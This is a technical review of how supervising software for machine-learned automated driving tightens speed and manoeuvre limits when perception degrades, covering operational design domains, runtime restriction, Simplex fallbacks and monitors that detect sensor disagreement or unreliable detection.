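# Operational envelopes for machine-learned driving: tightening limits when perception degrades

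## What an operational envelope is and why a learned driving function needs one

In automated driving, an operational envelope is the set of conditions and actions that a supervising layer of software permits a vehicle at a given moment, such as how fast it may go, how closely it may follow, and on which roads and in what weather it may drive. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, runs into fog. The fog shortens its detection range, the distance at which it detects a relevant object reliably enough to act on it. The driving software may still issue smooth steering and speed commands, because an object it has not detected does not affect its output.

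The supervisor is the layer that monitors the driving software and sets, checks or enforces its limits. If fog shortens the range of the car's sensors and the supervisor does nothing, the car may need more road to stop than its sensors cover. The supervisor can instead replace the driving software's command with one from another controller, or stop the car. It can also tighten the envelope, which here means lowering the permitted speed by an amount calculated from the shortened range and the braking distance, and letting the same software keep driving.

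A system that detects fog must still choose among these responses. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle no longer slows as quickly as it should. The monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Even if a supervisor detects the fog and sensibly lowers the speed, the car may still hit a pedestrian whom the cameras detect only at ten metres. How well a system detects degradation, how well it restricts driving, and how many crashes it prevents therefore have to be measured separately.

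### The driving function and its design domain

A learned driving function is software, trained on data, that perceives the road, plans the vehicle's motion, or does both in one network. In a modular design, a perception network turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a separate planner uses that list to choose a path. An end-to-end network converts sensor data directly into a trajectory or into steering and pedal commands.

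With the modular design, a supervisor can compare the object list with the readings of a second sensor. An end-to-end network may produce no such list, and its errors are also harder to define. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that a network predicting a steering angle is always off by some amount, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which the deviation counts as a failure.

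A developer sets a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, before anyone uses it. The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. It covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, along with traffic and road features that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", and instead defines the ODD as a subset of a larger operational domain, which consists of the terrain, roads, weather and traffic through which vehicles move. Shakeri's simple example of an ODD has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and no faster than 60 km/h. Each is true or false at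 a given time and place, so a computer can check it.

An ODD describes what the developer intended, though, and real conditions may differ. *OpenODD*, a concept paper from the automotive standards association ASAM, stresses this distinction and acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence on real roads. A car can therefore be within its defined ODD and still meet something its developer never considered. Regulators still rely on the concept. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft emphasised defining the ODD and required manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles in service, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

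### A fixed domain and a moving envelope

In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri work through an example of a sensing limit in a fixed ODD. They start from the UN regulation for automated lane keeping, which allows speeds up to 130 km/h and, on their reading, requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at that speed. They then measured the range of two sensor setups in CARLA, a driving simulator. A camera alone reached 204.8 metres by day and 135.0 metres at night, below the required 150. Adding a lidar left the daytime range unchanged and raised the night range to 193.4 metres.

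The camera-only car falls short at night, so the three authors write a restriction on night driving into its ODD. Their numbers are maximum ranges in a simulated village scene, and a real car's reliable detection range would probably be shorter. Shorter ranges would not change the approach, in which the developer excludes a whole region of conditions once, during design, for every car of that type.

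An operational envelope would instead use the same measurements to set a speed limit. The lane-keeping regulation sets its minimum range according to speed, so a car with 135 metres of range might still drive at night at a lower speed, provided its developer had included slower night driving in the ODD. If the lidar on the better-equipped car failed during a night journey, the supervisor could switch the car from the higher speed limit to the lower one while it was on the road. The envelope shrinks when perception gets worse and grows again when perception recovers, but it always stays within the ODD set by the developer.

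Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the car carry a representation of its ODD and modify it to match its current capabilities, so that the car keeps as much function as possible after a failure. Colwell and colleagues call the part of the ODD that remains permitted the restricted operational domain (ROD).

"Operational envelope" has no single standard meaning. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, use it almost interchangeably with ODD, but note that ISO/TS 23860, a technical specification for autonomous ships, also includes operation under human control. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes another maritime version that adds the abilities of human operators and the available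 fallbacks. *Safe AI* (2022) uses "safety envelope" for the part of the operating context that engineers know to be safe and try to enlarge. Most of these uses describe what a system can handle. For supervision, it is more useful to define the envelope narrowly, as what the supervisor permits right now, always within the ODD.

### Three ways for perception to go wrong

A perception fault is any loss of perception performance that matters for safety, whatever its cause. The most familiar cause is a hardware fault, such as dead or shifted pixels in a camera or noise that a sensor adds to its signal. Engineers have long experience with these defects, and a backup sensor can often replace the faulty one.

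Environmental impairments, such as fog, snow, low sun, darkness and water drops on a lens, degrade a sensor's signal without damaging its hardware. The effect depends on the equipment as well as the weather. Eichenseer and colleagues point out that cameras from two vendors can respond differently to the same sun glare.

The learned model can also be wrong when every component works, on a clear day with a clean lens. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives several examples. A network trained on a street-scene dataset with no category for dogs cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may fail on people in winter coats, and a truck detector may fail on a truck lying on its side. If someone paints black lines on the asphalt, the network may read them as a lane. Models also make mistakes on ordinary images. When the survey appeared, the leading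 object detector on COCO, a standard image benchmark, had a mean average precision of around 63% on test images of the same kind as its training images.

According to the survey, backup sensors do not help with cases like the winter coats or the overturned truck. That seems a little strong, since a lidar would at least detect something solid in the lane, and the survey says elsewhere that second sensors expose geometric inconsistencies. But a second range measurement cannot show what the object is.

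### Why nobody can list a learned model's errors in advance

Engineers specify what a conventional component should do and test it against that specification, but a network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, without a written rule. The limits of what it has learned are hard to locate, and its developers cannot easily trace how a given image led to a given answer. There are also too many possible images to test them all. Because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, its confidence score is a poor warning of error.

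Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing a factory robot with emergency braking in a car. The robot must not collide with people, and its engineers can turn that goal into a rule that compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car should stop for a pedestrian, but a slight deceleration may be enough for a moving vehicle ahead, and the laser does not distinguish the two. Stopping for everything the laser registers would make the car nearly useless. Camera pixels do contain the distinction, but no one can state "avoid the pedestrian" as a rule about raw pixel values. Engineers therefore have to monitor the learned model itself, without a complete account of correct behaviour to check it against.

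Checking whether an input resembles the training data is at best a partial substitute. The survey argues that many unfamiliar inputs are harmless and that some familiar ones produce errors.

An envelope avoids part of this problem because it limits the consequences of errors and does not require a list of them. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues on a learned obstacle detector whose errors threatened the vehicle only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles. If a supervisor keeps the car out of those combinations, the same errors do less damage. A car at 50 km/h has more time to recover from a late detection than one at 90 km/h, whether the delay came from fog, a failing sensor or an error in the network's output.

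Something has to prompt the supervisor to tighten the envelope. A broken camera and a bank of fog tend to leave traces in the signal, but a confident mistake on a clear day may leave none. A supervisor that reacts to visible degradation gives little protection against such mistakes, and only a margin that the car keeps at all times would help.

### What the supervisor can do

An override discards the driving function's output and uses another controller's command. For example, the neural simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues switches from a high-performance learned controller to a simpler, safe one when the system detects unsafe behaviour. This approach works poorly for perception because the simpler controller must also know where the obstacles are. Ferreira and colleagues note that in many practical settings designers struggle to build one that does not depend on machine learning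 for that knowledge. Switching controllers does not help if both use the same blinded camera.

The supervisor can instead correct an output, or the data behind it, and let the driving function continue. Software can remove haze from an image or recompute the scene from a backup sensor. When a network's classification is uncertain between "car" and "truck", the supervisor could use the broader label "vehicle", an extension that the survey suggests for future work. These corrections depend on a fairly good diagnosis, because a dehazing filter won't fix a pedestrian misclassification that haze didn't cause.

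Tightening the limits requires less diagnosis. The supervisor needs an estimate of system health, meaning what the sensors, software and vehicle can currently do, and it permits only what that estimate supports. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) states that a vehicle should perform only the manoeuvres for which it still has the required capabilities. In fog, that might rule out overtaking but still allow driving. This response keeps the driving function in control, which is its attraction but also its weakness, because the car still relies on a perception system that may no longer be reliable.

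When a vehicle cannot safely continue driving, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in lane or pulling over. (A draft amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would replace this term with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the UN rules.) The manoeuvre still carries some risk, which depends on where the vehicle stops. Thieme and colleagues describe how, in June 2022, more than half a dozen driverless taxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees came to move them. Nobody was hurt, but people could be if taxis blocked a fire station in the same way, and an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous in itself.

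A fail-operational system keeps running after a fault, possibly with reduced function, while a fail-safe system goes to a safe state. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) bases this distinction on the severity of the fault. Real designs combine the two. The supervisor in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) has five driving modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, a remote human driver, a human driver in the car, and an emergency stop that only the human safety driver can release.

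### Safety against availability, and who takes over

If a supervisor stopped the car at the slightest uncertainty, the car would have few high-speed crashes but would also complete few journeys. More caution means less availability, which is the share of the time in which the system can do its job. The supervisor can make two kinds of error. A missed degradation occurs when perception worsens and the supervisor does not detect it in time to act. An unnecessary restriction occurs when the supervisor tightens the limits although perception is adequate. For a given detector, a more sensitive threshold reduces missed degradations but increases unnecessary restrictions.

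Guérin and colleagues, whose scheme the survey describes, score a monitor on the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Graded limits reduce the conflict between safety and availability but don't remove it. A false alarm that lowers the speed by 20 km/h is easier to accept than one that ends the trip, but a sudden slowdown for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind.

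How much a missed degradation matters depends on whether a human is responsible for taking over. With driver assistance, a human watches the road and must take over when the system reaches its limits. In driverless operation (SAE Level 4), no one in the car has that duty. If heavy rain takes such a vehicle outside its ODD, Thieme and colleagues expect it to recognise this and reach a stable stop by itself. They also warn that when a design relies on human operators, those operators often get too little time to react.

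A remote operator does not change the requirement much, because the radio link can fail in the same storm as the camera. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* permits remote driving only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator or the connection. The same condition makes sense for the car in the fog. Its supervisor should permit only speeds from which the car can come to a safe stop with the perception it still has.

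## How a supervisor restricts the driving function without replacing it

To tighten an envelope, a supervisor has to translate a fact about equipment, such as a lidar that has stopped sending data, into a rule about driving, such as a lower speed limit at night. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) divides this job among health monitors, a restricted operational domain (ROD) manager, an ROD monitor and a system supervisor. These components form the supervising layer, and the system supervisor is the one that selects the response. The driving function is in a separate layer and keeps driving within whatever ROD its remaining capabilities support.

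### Following a lidar failure through the design

Suppose the simulated car of Eichenseer and colleagues is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway at night when its lidar fails. Its night-time range drops from 193.4 to 135.0 metres, below the 150 metres that they take the UN regulation to require at that speed.

The health monitors detect and report the failure. A simple monitor's yes or no for each component isn't enough here, because the next step depends on what the car can still do without the lidar. Colwell's team built on earlier Braunschweig work that included skill graphs, according to *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020), a review of how automated vehicles represent their own abilities. A skill graph breaks driving down into capabilities, records which ones depend on which others, and attaches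 a quality measure to each. Keeping a safe distance, for instance, depends on detecting vehicles ahead, and at night this car's long-range detection depends on the lidar. The graph would show the failed lidar as a loss of about 58 metres of night-time range.

The ROD manager uses the health data to work out which parts of the ODD the car must now avoid. It would remove night driving at 130 km/h but keep night driving up to a lower speed, say 110 km/h, if the developer's analysis supports that speed with 135 metres of range. It might leave daytime driving unchanged, because the lidar had added nothing to the camera's range in daylight. A cautious developer could still restrict daytime speed, since the car can no longer cross-check the camera. The output is a smaller domain with its own conditions, which a single speed limit could not express.

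The ROD monitor compares the car's present situation with that domain. At 130 km/h in the dark, the car is now outside it, although neither its speed nor the road has changed. If the lidar had failed at noon, the monitor might have found no violation until dusk, when the car would have crossed the boundary without any new fault. The monitor therefore has to keep checking while the car is moving, even though the manager needs to act only when capabilities change.

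The system supervisor then selects an operating mode. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* explains that in what Colwell and colleagues call a Degraded Operation Mode, the vehicle keeps driving with reduced capabilities and may finish its journey. The motorway car would slow to 110 km/h and continue. If the camera also failed, the permitted domain would probably be empty, and the system supervisor would have to select an emergency manoeuvre.

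### The difficulty of computing the domain

The ROD manager has the hardest task of the four components. If ten parts of a car can each either work or fail, there are 1,024 combinations, and a dirty lens or thin fog can cause any degree of partial failure, so no developer can test them all. Colwell and colleagues address this through traceability. They link the ODD to the functional requirements from the development process, so that a restriction follows from a requirement the car no longer meets.

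That works well for a requirement such as detection range. But if the network misses pedestrians in winter coats while every sensor is healthy, the ROD manager may work correctly and still leave the domain unrestricted, because the health report it receives is wrong.

Location also matters. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* considers a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks, and argues that a safety analyst cannot judge the effect of a failed front lidar without full knowledge of what the shuttle is doing and where. Dividing the ODD beforehand can keep the analysis manageable. The teleoperation paper describes Koopman and colleagues' idea of "μODDs", small subdomains with their own driving behaviour, such as slower and more careful driving on an icy road. A developer could check each subdomain before use, and the ROD manager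 would then only have to select among them. However, the limits would be coarser, because a car that narrowly failed the requirements of one subdomain could not operate in any part of it.

### What Waterloo built

Colwell's master's thesis of June 2018 reports a working implementation as well as the design, which Colwell built to prove that the approach was viable. According to the thesis, this proof of concept moved the University of Waterloo's research vehicle closer to Level 4 automation. The thesis also presents a tool that extracts the architecture of software built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for connecting robot software components. The Waterloo team used the tool to guide the integration of its vehicle and to make its safety and testing procedures easier to follow.

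The implementation is evidence that engineers can build the components and connect them to a real driving system, but not that the restrictions prevent crashes. To show that, the team would need many drives with realistic faults and a comparison with the same car driving unrestricted. The university's record lists the thesis as unreviewed, although the accompanying paper appeared at an established conference, the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium.

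### Simplex and the trusted controller

The neural simplex override is a version of the Simplex architecture, which replaces an unreliable controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify much more thoroughly. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how, before the system enters use, engineers determine an envelope of states, such as combinations of position and speed, from which the simpler controller can still keep the system safe. A monitor uses that envelope to determine when to switch to that controller.

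In Simplex, the envelope describes what the trusted controller can recover from, whereas in Colwell it is the ROD, which describes where the original driving function can still operate. A lidar failure therefore shrinks the ROD but changes the Simplex envelope only if the trusted controller also needed the lidar.

If the learned function fails to detect a stationary lorry on a clear night while every sensor is working, Colwell's health monitors may find no fault, so the supervisor imposes no restriction. A Simplex monitor with its own radar could detect the lorry, calculate that the trusted controller will soon have too little room to brake, and switch to that controller. It could do this without diagnosing the network or even establishing that the network has made an error. This gives Simplex an advantage over the ROD approach when the network makes a confident mistake in clear conditions.

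The advantage depends on the radar, though, because a trusted controller can drive without the faulty perception only if it has other perception that still works.

A trusted controller that only brakes in a straight line would need less information, but it should still have some about what is behind it. The teleoperation paper argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end safely. In an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could count as unsafe.

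Colwell's design avoids a second driver in most cases, but unlike Simplex, it relies on the learned function to drive acceptably on whatever input remains. A network trained on camera and lidar data together may perform worse without the lidar than a network trained on camera images alone, because it has learned to rely on both. The 135 metres that Eichenseer and colleagues measured for a camera-only setup would then overstate the motorway car's range without lidar. A developer would have to measure the actual network's range with its lidar input removed.

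### Adjusting the domain's parameters

*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, a two-page concept by Mut, Sauter and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center, argues that the ordinary operational design domain (ODD) treats a vehicle as either inside or outside it and offers no procedure for one that is gradually losing capability. The paper proposes an Adaptive ODD, which specifies the conditions for the impaired vehicle. When something fails, the system looks for a new set of ODD parameters that suits its reduced function and continues driving under those. If it can't find one, it may still have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

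Their example is a partial brake failure. A car whose brakes have lost half their force needs twice the braking distance from any given speed. The Adaptive ODD can respond by lowering the maximum speed or by increasing the minimum distance to other road users. This resembles an ROD, but it makes the choice of parameters explicit. The choice matters because a larger gap helps when the car ahead brakes but does little for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, where only a lower speed would help.

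Mut and colleagues argue that continued operation increases safety as well as availability, because the vehicle does not have to stop in an unknown or dangerous place such as the emergency lane. That is plausible for the brake fault, where the car still has working sensors and can measure how strongly it decelerates. A perception fault is harder. Driving on is safer than stopping only if the new limits are right, and the fault affects the information the system needs to set them.

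It is also unclear who approves the new parameters. Mut and colleagues define the Adaptive ODD as the conditions in which the impaired system is designed to operate, which suggests that engineers have analysed them in advance. But they also want the system to determine the parameters in real time. Both are possible if the developer validates either the method of calculation or a large set of precomputed answers. The paper presents a concept but no experiment, and its brake example does not show how a developer would do either.

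### Envelopes inside the driving function

Törngren and colleagues propose an architecture that divides the vehicle's driving intelligence into a nominal channel, which does the normal driving, and a simpler supervisor channel, which takes over after critical errors. The nominal channel predicts how nearby objects will move, estimates the current risk, and derives its own "dynamic driving envelopes" within which it rates the risk as acceptable. These envelopes change as the car and other road users move. A planner then chooses a manoeuvre and a path.

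Törngren and colleagues also describe how the nominal channel drives more conservatively for a short period when direct sunlight falls on the cameras. They still count this as normal operation. The car tightens its limits without a takeover and without activating a second controller.

The supervisor channel checks two kinds of condition. Internal constraints concern the state of the nominal channel, such as error reports from its software or a large deviation between its planned and actual path. External constraints concern the traffic situation. For these, the supervisor channel estimates the risk over the next few seconds from the scene it observes, and requires

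R̂(m, Δt) < R_max,

where m is the observed scene, Δt is a reasonable time to react, and R_max is the highest acceptable risk. Following another car too closely would push the estimate over the threshold.

In this formula, an undetected pedestrian is missing from m and adds nothing to the estimated risk, a weakness shared by any envelope based on perception. A driving system with a blinded camera might calculate a wide envelope because the road ahead appears empty. Törngren and colleagues therefore want the supervisor channel to have additional sensors that are independent of the nominal channel's and highly reliable over the short distances an emergency manoeuvre requires. The supervisor's analysis and planning software runs continuously so that it can take over at once.

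Törngren and colleagues argue that installing two complete driving systems instead would leave the problem of proving either one safe, and that somebody would still have to decide what happens when the two disagree. Nolte and colleagues add that full redundancy would be expensive and constrained by the physical limits of sensors. The car would also still need a monitor for its ODD, because duplicate computers would not make it suitable for conditions that its developer excluded.

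Törngren and colleagues doubt that the simpler supervisor could compensate for all the perception weaknesses of the nominal channel, and they warn that more defensive perception could produce false alarms that create new hazards. They clearly assign responsibility for hardware and software faults but leave responsibility for perception weaknesses to further research. This gap is serious for the car in fog, because fog may impair the sensors of both channels while every component is in working order. They call their work a position paper and a problem formulation, with simulation and experiments still to come, so it supports the logic of the arrangement but provides no evidence of its performance.

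Two patents show other ways to arrange the components. *Operational Envelope Detection with Situational Assessment*, by Fu, Pendleton and colleagues, describes a detector that compares information about the vehicle's sensors with the requirements of the ODD. It identifies whether the vehicle is within its ODD, or whether the system should adjust those requirements to suit the current sensor information. *Method to define safe drivable area for automated driving system*, by Liu and Qu, describes a monitor that updates the area its sensors effectively cover and determines where the vehicle can safely go. It then passes the driving commands through, limits them, or switches to a fail-operational behaviour. Limiting commands would give the system an option between doing nothing and replacing the driving function. The patents show that inventors have worked out such designs, but not that a manufacturer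 has put one on the road.

### Does the driving function receive the limits?

Nolte and colleagues argue that monitoring should be an integral part of the driving system, but that engineers often treat it as a separate layer. Such a layer can detect a fault and activate a fallback, but the driving function continues to choose manoeuvres without taking the fault into account. They criticise Törngren's architecture because it appears able only to switch between normal and degraded operation, with no way for the supervisor's findings to influence decisions in the nominal channel.

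The criticism is fair when only the supervisor channel detects a problem. In Törngren's design, the nominal channel sends the supervisor its sensor status, detected objects and planned path, and receives at most a signal that the supervisor is still running, so the supervisor cannot command it to slow down. But the nominal channel can slow down by itself when it detects the problem, as it does in the sunlight example.

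According to the review, Colwell and colleagues are among the few who explicitly consider using monitoring to influence the driving function, but they leave integrating the monitoring results into the driving algorithms to future work. The other exception in the review, a framework by Carr, includes a short simulation in which monitoring affects only the car's speed along its lane.

To show what integration would achieve, Nolte and colleagues treat driving as a choice from a set of actions. Let A_env be the actions that the surroundings allow, for instance those without an unacceptable chance of collision, and A_int the actions that the vehicle's own capabilities allow. The vehicle may choose only from

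A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int,

the actions that belong to both sets. They illustrate this with two automated cars at a junction, both of which need to go straight on. One has lost its sensor coverage to the rear. It can still cross, but it should avoid harsh braking, because it can't determine whether another vehicle is close behind. A right turn is also out, since it might hit a cyclist alongside. The other car has no coverage to its left and cannot perceive one arm of the junction, so stopping is its only admissible action.

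This illustrative example assumes that both cars have correct information about what their sensors no longer cover, but it shows that useful restrictions often concern manoeuvres. A lower speed limit would not make the car without rear coverage brake gently or stop it from changing lanes on a motorway.

A changing envelope therefore answers the objection only if the part of the system that chooses manoeuvres receives it. Suppose the motorway car is behind a coach travelling at 100 km/h and its planner starts an overtake at a planned 130 km/h. Gaining 50 metres on the coach would take 6 seconds at that speed, but 18 seconds if a separate layer caps the speed at 110 km/h after the overtake has begun. The cap works as intended, but it keeps the car in the overtaking lane three times as long with reduced perception. A planner that had received the new limit beforehand could have stayed behind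 the coach.

Full integration also has a drawback, because a learned planner may exceed a limit it has been given. Nolte and colleagues want the vehicle to adapt its manoeuvres to an ROD, but they note that such decisions can take seconds. They add that critical errors need a much faster response, which may require a redundant fallback layer. In the overtaking example, the planner should receive the 110 km/h limit before it chooses a manoeuvre, and a separate controller should enforce that limit if the planner's output exceeds it.

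## How the supervisor detects that perception has degraded

The lidar on the motorway car stopped sending data, which is about the easiest fault for a health monitor to detect. Fog is harder to detect because it thickens gradually, and a confident mistake by the network may produce no detectable sign. The supervisor can use signals ranging from simple equipment checks to trained predictors of a driving network's failures, but all of them miss some faults.

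### Hardware checks and measured conditions

Hardware diagnostics check whether a sensor delivers its data on time and whether the data looks like a healthy signal. Ferreira and colleagues describe how conventional signal processing does this for cameras. Software records the statistics of normal images, such as the camera's usual noise and lighting, and flags new images that differ from them. Engineers have used this approach to find water droplets in driving images. A vehicle can also measure the conditions around it directly, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour or visibility in metres.

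These signals detect broken sensors, bad light and bad weather well. They don't reveal a problem when the network has no category for a dog in view, because nothing is wrong with the image. They also measure the conditions rather than how well the network performs in them. To interpret a visibility of 200 metres, the supervisor needs a record of how often this network fails when visibility is that low.

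Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built such a record and turned it into a monitor. They ran a public object detector, YOLOv5x6, on images from the BDD100k driving dataset and noted where it missed objects. For each image, they also had the weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. After they removed images with incomplete labels, 6,127 remained for training and 2,626 for validation. A learning algorithm then grouped images taken in similar conditions and gave each group a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable in those conditions. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image belongs to each group to a degree that depends on how closely it resembles the group's typical example.

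The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One consists of very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other of images of certain overcast city streets in daytime. Because people can read the rules, Salvi and colleagues could write the other eight groups as an ODD in the ISO 34503 format, with the two unreliable ones as exclusions. An engineer can check such a document, and a supervisor could use it to decide where to tighten its limits. Even in the permitted conditions, though, their safety calculation, which includes a margin for sampling error, puts the rate of missed detections at about 23% of frames.

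They then tested the rules as a runtime alarm on validation images from within this ODD. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car directly ahead, and scored each monitor on three measures that Guérin and colleagues proposed. Safety gain is the share of images with a hazardous miss and an alarm. Residual hazard is the share with a hazardous miss and no alarm, and availability cost is the share with an alarm but no hazardous miss.

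| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered, but it caught none of the hazardous misses, so the abstract's claim of a better increase in safety does not hold for the errors that matter most. Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain inside an ODD that already excluded the bad conditions. That would explain a small gain, but some hazards did remain. The neural network caught most of them, but it raised an alarm on three-quarters of all images. The safety percentages are based on only about a dozen hazardous images, so a few more could change how the monitors rank on safety. The estimates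 of lost availability are based on far more images and are more trustworthy.

This result is expected because the monitor receives light, weather and image quality, and a detector can miss a car in ordinary light. Measured conditions are therefore more useful for setting a standing limit for a type of situation than for warning of a particular error. The test also used single still images, so it can't show whether an alarm would have come early enough for a moving car.

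### Disagreement between sensors and models

If the radar reports an obstacle where the camera reports none, at least one of them is wrong. The supervisor can detect this without a list of the camera network's errors. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed this idea for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion module that merges their results. Together they produce four object lists, which can be compared in six pairs.

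For each pair of sensors, the monitor runs three tests within the area that both cover. It checks whether the two lists contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether they have the same class. A failed test shows that one of the two lists is wrong but not which one. The pattern across all 18 tests helps identify the faulty sensor. If the camera disagrees with all the other sensors and they agree with each other, the camera is probably at fault. Antonante and colleagues computed the most probable set of faults with a factor graph, which is a probabilistic model. They trained it on simulated drives, where the simulator supplies the true positions of all obstacles.

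Antonante and colleagues designed ten difficult scenarios in the LGSVL driving simulator, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, an overturned truck in the lane, and two turkeys walking into the road, and varied the time of day and the weather. The monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, producing 1,650 sets of results, and 165 of these served as test data. The factor graph identified faults with an overall accuracy of 93.3%. (The text of the paper gives the overall figure as 96.7%, but that covers only faults in the object lists, not faults in the modules that produce them.) Accuracy overstates performance here because most possible faults are absent most of the time, so a monitor that reports none still scores well. The factor graph's recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults that occurred, and its precision was 85%, so about one in seven of the faults it reported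 was false.

Raising an alarm whenever any test failed correctly indicated whether anything was wrong 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the factor graph, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A supervisor could use this simpler rule to justify slowing down a little and the factor graph to identify which sensor has failed, as the ROD manager requires.

In another scenario, which was not part of the monitor's training, a deer crossed a straight road. The radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor raised its first alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second (about 30 km/h). Full braking from that speed stops the car in 1.4 seconds. Over ten repeats in different light and weather, the monitor gave an average of 7.5 seconds' warning and raised no false alarms.

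The warning left ample time to stop, but nothing in the experiment acted on it, and the car hit the deer. The stopping time was calculated rather than measured. The margin would also shrink at higher speed. The alarm came roughly 60 metres before the collision point. At 90 km/h, a car would cover that distance in 2.4 seconds and need about 52 metres to stop, braking at the same rate.

A real car acted on such an alarm in tests by Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), described in *Connected Dependability Cage*. They fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with two detection networks, one using cameras and the other lidar, and compared the class, distance and size of the objects each network detected. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried the same comparison on a model car in a laboratory, in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. The monitor compares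 objects only inside a zone that grows with the car's speed and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant car in the next lane has no effect.

In parking-lot tests, the team fixed a poster of a car to a box and placed the box on the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

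This shows that the chain from disagreement to braking can work on a real vehicle. But Aslam and colleagues describe individual scenes and give no error rates, so their results don't show how often the monitor would miss a fault or stop for no reason. Their design excludes a faulty network by majority vote, which requires at least three networks, but the car had only two. They also planned to switch to a simpler, rule-based lidar detector when the learned networks become unreliable, but did not test this. The comparison zone is also a problem for graded limits, because a disagreement counts only when the object is close enough to matter for braking, and by then there may be little room for anything gentler than a stop.

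### Blind spots that the monitor shares

Partway through the deer scenario, the alarm stopped. The deer had moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's, and for a few metres neither the lidar network nor the camera network detected it. Every object list showed an empty road, so every test passed even though the car was closer to the deer than when the alarm began. A supervisor that restored the normal speed limit as soon as the alarm stopped would have let the car accelerate towards the deer.

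Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish just because it leaves a sensor's view. That would fix this case because the radar had detected the deer earlier, but it wouldn't help if all three detectors had missed the deer from the start.

They also calculated how many simultaneous faults their 18 tests can identify with certainty. The tests can identify five if a test always fails when at least one of the lists it compares is wrong, but only three if a test may pass when everything it compares is wrong. Under the still weaker assumption they used for the non-probabilistic method in their experiments, the number is zero. The formal guarantee therefore depends heavily on sensors not making the same mistake at the same time.

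Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If half of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as fog or an animal that neither network learned to recognise, both miss it about once in 200 cases, or 50 times as often. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that engineers never assume failures are independent and that they estimate the correlation from experimental data where they can. None of the three monitoring studies reports such an estimate.

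It is easy to build in common causes of failure by accident. Two networks trained on the same labelled images share the gaps in those labels. In Apollo, half of the 18 tests compare a sensor with the fusion module, whose output already depends on that sensor. The safest sensor to check a camera against is probably one that works on a different physical principle and whose processing does not depend on the same training data.

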